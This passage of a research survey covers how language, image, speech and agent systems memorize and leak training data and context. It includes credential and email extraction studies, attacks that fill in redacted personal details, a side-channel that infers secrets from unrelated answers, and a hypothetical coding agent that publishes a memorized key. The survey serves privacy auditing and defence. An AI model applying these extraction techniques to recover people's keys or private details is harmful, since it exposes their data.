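| Images | VAR-d30 copied 698 of 5,000 selected images, given part of each image | Stable Diffusion copied 107 images in a search using 350,000 captions |
| Text | 213 of 3,000 email addresses were extractable | 16 of 3,000 email addresses were extractable |

Only the two text results come from a controlled comparison, with the same training data, tokenizer, computation, model size and prompts. They are good evidence that the choice between autoregression and diffusion affects how much training text can be extracted with a prefix, but weaker evidence about what the models memorized, because a diffusion model can reproduce more when it is given the text on both sides of a missing passage. The puzzle experiment used the same training data for both methods and gave neither model a prefix, but its models differed in size.

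The two image results can't isolate the effect of the generation method because the models differed in size and training data and received different prompts. The membership tests on ImageNet models are a better comparison because the models were trained on the same images, but these tests measure how well training images can be detected rather than how often the models copy them.

Neither column isolates the effect of the medium. VAR-d30 and the autoregressive text model also differ in size and training data, and an image counts as a copy at an SSCD score of 0.75, while an email address must match exactly. The controlled comparison of image and 3D shape generators suggests that the medium can matter when both models use diffusion, but it did not include text or sound.

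## Private and hazardous material in training data

The harm a model can do by reproducing private or dangerous material depends on how exact the copy has to be. An exact-match test works well for email addresses, because an address with one wrong character doesn't reach its owner, but a slightly wrong picture of a face can still identify the person.

### How exact a copy must be to do harm

A credential, such as a password or an access key, works only if every character is right. If a model reproduces a 36-character key with two characters wrong, and each character can be any of 62, about 2.3 million keys differ from the model's version in exactly two places, far more than most services would let anyone try. A ten-digit phone number with two wrong digits leaves only 3,645 possibilities, and knowing the area code can shorten the list.

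Even a poor copy of a face, a voice or a medical scan can identify someone. Stable Diffusion generated an instantly recognizable picture of Barack Obama that was too different from every training image to count as a copy.

Facts about a person and dangerous instructions can do harm even when a model paraphrases them. Suppose a training document contains the sentence "Maria Lopez started treatment for HIV in March", and a model writes "Lopez has been on HIV medication since the spring". No two consecutive words match, but the model has revealed the diagnosis. A model can also leak the logic of a company's software this way. In one example from Meeus and colleagues, a model rewrote a function that limits how often a program accepts requests. Its version behaved exactly like the original in every test, although the BLEU score between the two was only 0.40.

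Verbatim memorization rates overstate the risk from a model that mostly recites software licenses and other boilerplate, and understate it for a model that rewords medical records or draws recognizable faces.

### Real and invented credentials

Many access keys have a fixed length and always start with the same few characters, so a code model can easily invent a convincing one. To tell whether a generated key is real, researchers can try it on the service, which works only if the key is still active, or search for it in public code. A match is strong evidence that the model copied the key, but the search can't confirm a key that appeared only in private code, which would be a more serious leak.

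*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) reports that GitHub's Copilot produced 2,702 plausible keys, of which 200 were found on GitHub. Counting every plausible key as a leak would therefore have exaggerated the confirmed number more than thirteenfold. The researchers tried only three kinds of key on live services, all for test environments. Two keys worked, but both were harmless examples from public documentation.

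Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a higher share of real keys when they tested open models in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*. They collected 1,200 public code files containing six common kinds of credential and had five code models complete each file from just before the credential. Of the 6,000 completions, 2,684 looked plausible and 1,076 were real, meaning that they worked or the researchers found them on GitHub outside usage examples. The number of real credentials ranged from 95 for StableCode-3B to 358 for CodeLlama-13B.

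The total of 1,076 combines results from all five models, so it may count the same credential several times. The most common kind was a Stripe test key, which can't move real money. The count also depended heavily on the extraction method. With the same models and files, two other methods found 845 and 230 real credentials, so a low count can result from a weak method.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, avoided the problem of checking keys by creating their own. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 keys from each of five services. With greedy decoding, the models reproduced an average of 28 to 44 of each service's 100 keys. All three models reproduced more than half of the Google keys but at most 14 of the OpenAI keys. Key length may be one reason for the difference between services, since some services'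 keys have about 35 characters and others over 100. Fine-tuning on files chosen because they contain keys probably causes far more memorization than ordinary training, where keys are a tiny part of the data.

Even with the researchers' stronger method, most of the plausible keys were invented. The share that were real ranged from about 2% for OpenAI keys to 24% for Google keys.

Zhao and colleagues also report six keys from deployed models: three from a Qwen model, one from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. All six matched public code on GitHub. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't try them on live services, so some may no longer work. Their method also uses a second model, and the second models in the controlled tests had been trained on public code. If the deployed tests used a similar model, it could have supplied some of the keys. The controlled tests don't have this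 problem, because their keys were new.

A key posted on GitHub is already exposed, but a model may still reproduce it after its owner deletes the file. The owner can make the copy useless by revoking the key, but people have no similar remedy when a model reproduces their face or medical history.

#### Keys compared with other personal details

Code models may leak keys and passwords less often than less sensitive details. In *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics*, Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned code models on 9,000 Java files that contained names, usernames, email addresses, IP addresses, passwords or keys. The models learned IP addresses easily and leaked them often, but keys and passwords were harder to learn and leaked less.

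This does not necessarily conflict with the finding by Speicher and colleagues that models memorize high-entropy random strings faster, because their experiment compared random strings with each other. Many programs use the same few IP addresses, such as the one that refers to the user's own computer, so a model can often get an IP address right without memorizing a particular file. To find out how much of the difference comes from memorization, a tester would need to compare the results with those for similar files the models had not seen.

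### Personal details in text

The usual test, which checks whether a model reproduces a 50-token suffix exactly, measures leaks of personal details only indirectly. On the Enron emails, Hayes and colleagues found that Pythia 12B reproduced 3.07% of the suffixes with greedy decoding and would reproduce up to 16.07% with unlimited random attempts. Some of these suffixes may be legal disclaimers that contain no personal details. The test can also miss leaks, because it counts a suffix with a correct home address as a failure if a comma is wrong.

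Wang and Asokan counted the individual personal details that models recovered. In one scenario they considered, a company trains a diffusion language model on its emails and later has to publish them with the personal details blacked out, perhaps because of a court order. Someone could then ask the model to fill in the gaps. The researchers simulated this with two models fine-tuned on 10,000 Enron emails. The table shows the share of details each model recovered, first exactly and then with errors allowed.

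| Model and detail | Exact | At most one wrong token | At most two wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, email addresses | 40.5% | 43.4% | 47.3% |
| LLaDA-8B, phone numbers | 28.9% | 35.3% | 41.3% |
| Dream-7B, email addresses | 10.8% | 18.6% | 27.0% |
| Dream-7B, phone numbers | 35.8% | 42.0% | 47.9% |

Before fine-tuning, neither model exactly recovered more than 2.1% of the email addresses or 0.3% of the phone numbers, so they learned most of these details from the emails. Near misses are weaker evidence of this learning. Dream already got 9.3% of the email addresses right to within two tokens before fine-tuning, probably because many addresses follow a predictable pattern.

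The risk is much lower without the rest of the email. Given a fixed amount of text from before the gap, LLaDA recovered only about 2% of the email addresses. It had to generate everything between the prompt and the address, so it could easily make a mistake before reaching the address. About a third of the addresses it generated were real addresses from the emails, so an attacker would also have to separate these from the invented ones.

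Redacting a document therefore gives limited protection if somebody has already trained an accessible model on the original. However, the models in this study were fine-tuned on five passes through the emails. The rates would probably be much lower for an email that appeared once among trillions of tokens of web text.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* leaves open how later training changes the risk. Wang and Asokan tested one case by training LLaDA to follow instructions after it had learned the emails. The model then recovered fewer email addresses, but in three of four tests it recovered about as many phone numbers as before, or slightly more. Wang and Asokan suggest that instruction training overwrites email addresses because the addresses resemble ordinary language, while phone numbers are too different from ordinary language to be affected.

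Medical text has given different results, at least in older models. Wang and Asokan cite three attempts to recover personal details from BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, after it was fine-tuned on clinical or general text. None worked reliably. BERT is far smaller than current models, so these results are only weak evidence that a hospital could fine-tune a modern model on its records without exposing patients' personal details.

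### Faces, patient images and voices

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports that 58% of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion showed a recognizable person. Users can also get a real person's face by accident, as happened with the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt". In both cases the researchers identified the copies by comparing them with training images. A privacy test would instead need to measure whether people who know someone, or a face-recognition program, could identify that person from the output.

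The image studies described so far do not report extraction rates for medical scans, but two of their findings suggest that the risk could be higher for scans than for web photographs. Diffusion models begin copying sooner when their training sets are small, and a hospital may have only a few thousand scans of a particular kind. Models also memorize unusual images after fewer repetitions, so a patient with a rare deformity may be at greater risk than one with a typical scan.

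Copies of medical scans would be hard to count in a model's output. Two healthy chest X-rays look much alike, so a general image-similarity score could wrongly treat different patients' scans as copies. Requiring a higher score might miss a scan that the model had brightened or cropped, even if a distinctive implant still identified the patient. As a baseline, a tester could measure how closely the model's outputs resemble scans from patients outside the training data.

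Exact copying is an even poorer measure of harm for voices. A synthesis model can imitate someone saying words they never said, so the output matches no recording. The speech-recognition canaries and membership tests described earlier don't measure how often synthesis models reproduce private recordings.

### Reciting hazardous material and learning from it

A language model can reproduce a dangerous laboratory protocol word for word, or it can learn enough from many sources to explain the procedure in different words. An extraction test detects only the word-for-word copy. But the explanation may be more useful to someone who wants to do harm, because the model can adapt it and answer questions about it. A model that recites a protocol may be unable to correct mistakes in it.

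A low verbatim rate is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model has a dangerous capability. To test for such a capability, experts could judge whether the model's answers are correct and would help with the task. They could then compare the answers with those of a similar model trained without the hazardous documents, just as researchers use a reference model to measure memorization of code.

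The main extraction studies have looked at books, code, personal details and ordinary images. They do not report how often models reproduce weapons instructions verbatim, so there is little direct evidence on this. Since models memorize widely copied passages most readily, they are probably most likely to reproduce hazardous text that is already easy to find.

An image model trained on sexual images of children could reproduce a particular victim's picture, or combine what it has learned from different images to generate a new one. Both are harmful, but only the first is memorization. Memorization of these images is hard to measure because an extraction test normally compares outputs with the originals, which most researchers can't legally possess.

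### Filtering the training data

A model can't memorize a document it never trains on, so removing private or hazardous material before training can in principle keep the model from reproducing it exactly or closely, and from learning its content. In practice, how well this works depends on what the filter misses.

Keys with a fixed format are among the easiest private details to find. Passwords and names are harder, since they can look like any other word. Yang and colleagues tried three existing detection tools and found them unsatisfactory, so they combined pattern matching with a language model and checked a sample by hand. They estimate that between 84% and 95% of the details they collected were plausible. This estimate doesn't measure how many details they missed, which matters more to a developer trying to remove every password.

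Removing exact copies of a passage isn't enough either, because a model can learn it from near-duplicates, as the deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues showed. Hazardous knowledge is even harder to remove, because a model may learn the same procedure from textbooks, papers and forum posts that share no wording. A filter broad enough to catch all of these would probably also remove harmless science.

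### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. For any possible result of training, it guarantees that

P(result with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit on the ratio fails. To provide this protection, the program clips each example's influence on the weights, as in the speech-recognition experiments, and then adds random noise.

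Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, tested differential privacy on six code models with between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 25 recent Python projects, once normally and three times with differential privacy, at ε values of 10, 1 and 0.1. They then prompted the models with the first half of each of 3,000 100-token snippets and generated five completions per prompt. They counted exact matches separately from near copies, which had to score above 0.85 on CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also compares code structure. They excluded snippets that the models had memorized before fine-tuning.

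Even at its mildest setting, ε = 10, differential privacy reduced copying of software licenses by about 70% and of import statements by almost 100%, but it reduced copying of control flow, such as loops and conditions, by only about 20%. Most of the copied control flow was near copies, so differential privacy seems to work less well for the part of a program most likely to contain business logic. The figure for licenses is less reliable because they made up only 0.7% of the snippets, or about 21.

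The fine-tuned models remained about as good at programming. The method should allow this, because it hides individual examples while the model learns patterns that many examples share. For the same reason, it wouldn't stop a model from learning a dangerous technique that appears in hundreds of documents.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so a result could be 22,000 times as likely with the example as without it. Catal and colleagues also set δ to one divided by the number of training examples, a condition that a program would satisfy even if it published one randomly chosen example. The measured fall in copying is therefore better evidence of privacy than the guarantee.

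Differential privacy also protects each snippet individually. If a programmer pastes the same password into 20 snippets, the ε for all of them together is up to 20 times as high. The study didn't measure credentials separately. It also covered only fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well differential privacy would protect keys that a model memorized before fine-tuning.

### Training against recitation

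A developer can also train a finished model to avoid reciting what it has memorized. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) found 16,000 web passages that a model could complete almost exactly and had another model paraphrase them. They then trained the first model to favor the paraphrases over the originals.

The researchers counted a passage as copied if more than half of it appeared in the output in the same order, with gaps allowed, so the test also counts fairly loose copies. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of excerpts copied fell from 15.6% to 1.6% for books and from 33.4% to 21.6% for web text. The training also suppressed copying that users may want, reducing the share of famous books and poems whose opening the model could quote on request from 26.5% to 1.5%.

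Meanwhile, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 64.0 to 61.2. A model can therefore recite much less while answering general knowledge questions almost as well. The questions weren't about the suppressed passages, so the scores don't show how much information from those passages the model retained. But the method aims to preserve meaning, and a good paraphrase of dangerous instructions would still be dangerous. A paraphrase of a web page could also keep a phone number unchanged. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method alone doesn't fully address privacy risks or copying that uses different words.

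The memorized text also stays in the model. In another experiment, the researchers trained Tulu 3 8B, an instruction-following version of Llama 3.1, to copy or avoid copying depending on a setting in its instructions. It copied 7.6% of web excerpts with copying off and 16.1% with it on. The weights were the same in both cases, so anyone who can change the setting can bring much of the copying back.

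## Leakage from multimodal and agentic systems

Most extraction studies prompt a model in one medium and look for copies in its direct output, but many current systems are more complicated. A multimodal model handles several media, so it may learn something from a photograph and reveal it in writing. An agent is a model that works through a task with tools such as a file editor or a web browser. It can leak the files and messages it is working with as well as its training data.

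### Learning in one medium and recalling in another

In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns people's names from photographs can also name them from written descriptions. They invented 100 people and, for each person, generated 100 photographs and 100 descriptions for training, plus one photograph and one description for testing. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model that reads images and text but outputs only text. Some versions learned the names from photographs alone and others from descriptions alone.

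| Learned names from | Correct names from a new photograph | Correct names from a new description |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100% | 62–68% |
| Descriptions | 35–36% | 100% |

Random guessing among the 100 names would be right 1% of the time, so much of what the model learned carried over. These figures come from versions of the model that also learned a second fact about each person. In a separate experiment, larger models got more names right in both media, but the share that carried over stayed about the same.

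The model had to recognize people from new pictures and descriptions, so this experiment measures knowledge of facts rather than verbatim copying. It still matters for privacy, because if a company trains a model on labeled photographs of its staff, someone may be able to get an employee's name by typing a description. A tester who used only descriptions would miss about a third of the names the model had learned from photographs, and one who used only photographs would miss almost two-thirds of those it had learned from descriptions.

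The same problem affects attempts to remove information. Wen and colleagues tried to make the models forget the original names by training them on wrong ones. When they paired the wrong names with descriptions, a model that had learned the original names from photographs named far fewer people from descriptions but could still name most of them from photographs. A developer who tested the model only with descriptions would wrongly conclude that it had forgotten the names.

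Models can also retain details that have nothing to do with their task. In another experiment, the researchers printed a three-digit number on each training photograph but trained the model only to name the person. They almost never got the model to produce the numbers. They then ran a membership test, which checked whether the model predicted the name better when the photograph showed the person's own number instead of someone else's. After 100 passes through the data, the test scored about 0.70, where guessing would score 0.5. An agent trained on screenshots could retain a similar trace of an account number in the corner of the screen, even if nobody can extract it.

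#### Drawing a picture and describing it

Wen and colleagues changed the input medium but always asked for text, whereas Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) changed the output medium in *Modal Aphasia*. They had ChatGPT-5 draw nine well-known film posters from memory and describe the same posters in separate conversations. About 6% of the details they checked in the pictures were wrong, compared with 45% in the descriptions. For example, the model described Harry Potter holding a wand on a poster where he holds a sword.

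Nine posters are a small sample, and OpenAI has not published the model's design. The researchers therefore ran a controlled test with two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, which they fine-tuned on the names and portraits of 600 invented people. When given a name, the models drew the person's hair, eyes and accessories accurately, but they did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the same features.

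The fine-tuning changed only the language part of each model, which both tasks use, so a separate image component can't have memorized the faces. The researchers suggest the training data may be responsible, since a website is more likely to show a film's title with its poster than with a detailed description of the poster.

A model that can't describe a patient's photograph from its training data may still be able to reproduce it as an image. Some models can't output images, so the photograph could remain in the weights with no direct way for a user to extract it. If the developer later added image output, users might be able to extract it.

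### Leakage from weights and leakage from context

An agent's context is everything the model receives while it works, including the user's messages, open files, tool results and notes from earlier sessions. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a credential can reach an agent through written instructions, text a program prints, or environment variables, which are settings the computer passes to programs.

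If an agent copies a password from an open file into an email, the password has leaked from the agent's context, which is not training-data extraction. The same leak could happen with a password created a minute earlier. Keeping the password out of the context would prevent the leak, but removing it from the training data would not.

#### Secrets that influence other answers

Information can leak from a model's context even when the model never states it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a random number and told them to keep it secret. All eight refused to reveal it when asked directly. The researchers then gave the models ordinary, unrelated requests and trained a second model to infer the number from the answers.

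In the most revealing setup, the second model inferred the exact four-digit number that Claude Opus 4.6 had been told to protect in 82% of cases, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. For two of the eight models, it did no better than chance at this length. The researchers think the number leaks mainly because a model avoids it in its other answers, which leaves a pattern. Searching the answers for the number would not detect this.

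The effect was weaker for information about people. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 some of a fictional user's memories, such as health conditions and financial events, along with routine writing tasks. At a false-positive rate of 2.4%, their method detected 14.0% of the memories in the context. A language model that looked for the memories in the text detected 8.2%. The test covered only one user profile, so the rates could be quite different for others.

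Neither experiment extracted training data. The researchers chose the secret numbers at random and put them in the context after training, so the weights could not have encoded which number to protect. They also varied which memories the model received.

#### A word from the prompt in a transcript

Speech recognition has a simpler form of context leakage. Companies often give the model a list of names or a project description so that it spells unusual words correctly. *When Helpful Context Leaks* (Züfle and Niehues, 2026) describes a speaker who says "Texas" while the model's prompt mentions a confidential project called "Nexus". The model writes "Nexus", which reveals the project's name to anyone who reads the transcript.

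To measure this, they created 679 pairs of similar-sounding words, with one word spoken in a recording and the other placed in the prompt. They tested two speech models that they had first trained to use such prompts. The models sometimes wrote the prompt word instead of the spoken one, and did so more often when the prompt word was part of a sentence. They did not make this substitution when the word was left out of the prompt. The recording was the same each time, so the difference must have come from the prompt.

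The researchers also fine-tuned the models on recordings that contained the other word. This caused almost no leakage by itself, but it made the models much more likely to write the word when it was also in the prompt. Leakage in the combined case was therefore partly due to training, although the models still received the word in the prompt and did not have to recall it from their weights.

Shared voice assistants can also reveal one person's secrets to another. In *VoxPrivacy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech models on conversations in which one person confides something and someone later asks about it. The model should answer only if the voice belongs to the person who confided it. Most of the open models chose correctly only about half the time, no better than random guessing.

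#### Information saved between sessions

Some agents save notes about their users in a separate store and retrieve them in later sessions. This doesn't change the model's weights, though it can look like memorization when an agent repeats something it received weeks earlier.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random strings in 500 chat histories and tested whether an agent would reveal them. When the agent stored users' messages unchanged, it revealed 73% of the strings with Gemma 3 12B and 70% with GPT-4o-mini. When it stored only a summary of key facts, it revealed 29% and 28%. Its accuracy on questions about its users also fell by about five percentage points, a relatively small loss for the added privacy.

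However, summaries made deletion harder. In a smaller test with 50 chat histories, the researchers deleted the original message but left the summary. They still recovered the string in about a fifth of cases, as often as when they deleted nothing. When they also removed the string from the summary, they never recovered it. If the provider had also trained a model on the conversation, deleting both records would still leave any copy in the weights.

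### A constructed example: a published credential

In a hypothetical case, a programmer pastes an access key for a payment service into a session with a coding agent. The agent's developer trains its next model on that session, and the model memorizes the key. Months later, a different user asks the agent to build an online shop. The agent writes the first programmer's key to a settings file and uploads the file to a public code repository.

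*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that people put credentials in coding sessions. It analyzes keys and other secrets in the prompts of real ChatGPT coding conversations.

Developers also train on such sessions. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from April 24, 2026, it would train models on inputs, outputs and code snippets from individual Copilot users who did not opt out. Business and enterprise accounts are exempt. The data can include snippets from sessions in private repositories, though GitHub doesn't train on the repositories' stored contents. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* (2026), tests with Microsoft employees' data had already led users to accept more of Copilot's suggestions, so GitHub has good reason to use these sessions.

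GitHub says it uses filters to detect and remove sensitive data. In the example, the key presumably gets past such a filter, which is plausible for an unusual password but less so for a key with a well-known format.

The evidence that a model would memorize the key and write it in a file is mixed. Models can reproduce keys after fine-tuning on files that contain them, and Copilot has produced keys that also appear on GitHub. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero and Gu (2025) found that models also readily reproduce examples from later training stages, when developers teach them to follow instructions and solve problems. But none of this shows that a model would memorize one key among millions of sessions, or write it during an ordinary task. The risk would be higher if the key appeared many times, for example because the agent's log repeated the conversation at every step.

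SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of public commits (sets of changes saved to a repository) written with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. These figures don't show that Claude Code caused the difference, since people may use it more often on projects that need keys. They also don't show whether the secrets came from the model's weights or from the user's own files.

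No source cited here documents a single key passing through the whole sequence. In a simpler and probably more common failure, the agent publishes the second user's own key from an open file, which requires neither training on sessions nor memorization. But only leakage from the weights would give that user a stranger's key that isn't in the agent's context.

### How agents could change exposure

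A memorized secret does more harm if other people can see it. The expected number of published secrets is roughly

files written × chance that a file contains a memorized secret × chance that such a file becomes public

Automatic publication can increase exposure even if the model's extraction rate stays the same. In an invented example, agents write 10 million files, one in a million contains a memorized secret, and half of those become public, so five secrets are published. If a person checked every file before publication and caught 90% of the secrets, the expected number would fall to 0.5.

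Long outputs give a model more opportunities to reproduce a secret. A standard extraction test covers 50 tokens, while an agent may write thousands of lines of code, with many places where a key or an address would fit. The agent's output also becomes part of its context. If it starts to reproduce a memorized file, the first lines may help it continue, just as Llama 3.1 70B continued a novel from its own output. But a long session also adds unrelated material, which can make a memorized passage less likely to appear.

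Agents also make many attempts, rewriting files and rerunning programs until something works. But attempts within a session share much of their context, so ten rewrites in one session may reveal less memorized text than ten separate sessions.

An earlier draft, an error message or a program's printed output may contain a secret even when the final file does not. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of security in AI-assisted programming, notes that repository scanners miss such temporary outputs because they examine only stored files. It recommends research on systems in which agents never hold long-lived credentials directly. Such systems would reduce leaks from the context and leave fewer useful credentials in the logs for a later model to memorize.

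Other programmers may also copy a public file that contains a leaked key, and a developer may then collect several copies for a new training set. Repeated copies could make the next model more likely to reproduce the key, although this full sequence is an inference.

#### Later training

Training on logged sessions can move a secret from one user's context into the weights, where it could reach other users. Later training, even on unrelated data, can also change the exposure of secrets already in the weights.

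*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that models revealed more of the personal details they had already memorized after researchers rewarded them for correct answers to harmless factual questions. The rate for decoy details, used as a control, stayed flat, so the models were not simply guessing more. The largest model had the biggest increase.

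Other training can have the opposite effect. When Wang and Asokan trained a model to follow instructions, it recovered fewer of the email addresses it had learned earlier. But *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) points out that a low recovery rate does not mean the information is gone. An audit of one version of a model is therefore weak evidence about the next version.

### What an audit should record

An audit of an agent should record where each leak came from. A tester can generate random strings that look like access keys and give the agent the same tasks under four conditions:

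| | String not in context | String in context |
|---|---|---|
| String not in training data | False matches | Leakage from context |
| String in training data | Leakage from weights | Leakage with both sources present |

Suppose the string appears in 4% of outputs when it is only in the context, 1% when it is only in the training data, 9% when it is in both, and 0% when it is in neither. The two sources reinforce each other, as they did in the speech-recognition experiment, because 9% is more than the 5% their separate rates add up to. An audit that tested them separately would underestimate the risk.

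Only someone who can train the model can run all four conditions. An outside tester can instead save the complete context, including retrieved notes and tool results, and check whether it contains the leaked string. If it does, the output is not evidence of memorization. The check should include images, because a text search would miss a key that the agent read from a screenshot. The tester should also turn off web search, since the agent might find a published key online.

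For multimodal systems, the audit should record the medium of both the input and the output. A system that accepts and produces text, images and sound has nine possible pairs of input and output media. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multi-Modal LLM Unlearning* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses part of this approach to test whether a model has forgotten private facts, scoring image-based and text-based questions separately. The models tested output only text, so the test would not detect a face that a model could draw but not describe.

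The audit should count rejected drafts and repeated tool calls as attempts, and record the length of each output and every place the secret reached. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between choosing a tool, running it and verifying the result. If an agent writes a key in a draft, saves it in a file, then tries to upload the file and fails, the key has appeared in the output but has not become public.

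Each result also needs a matched comparison. This could be a second set of random strings that the agent never receives or, for code, a reference model that has the same tools and files but was not trained on the logged sessions.

Random strings make leaks easy to attribute, but they don't show whether an agent reveals a diagnosis or a business rule in different words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have this limit. Barbero and Gu estimate that searching for similar text would have undercounted the training data they extracted by at least a factor of ten. Auditors should therefore also plant invented facts, such as a fictional patient's illness, and check whether the output conveys them in any wording.

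A finding of no leaks means little without the number of sessions tested. If 10,000 independent sessions produce no leaks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent running a million similar sessions a day would leak in about 300 of them.
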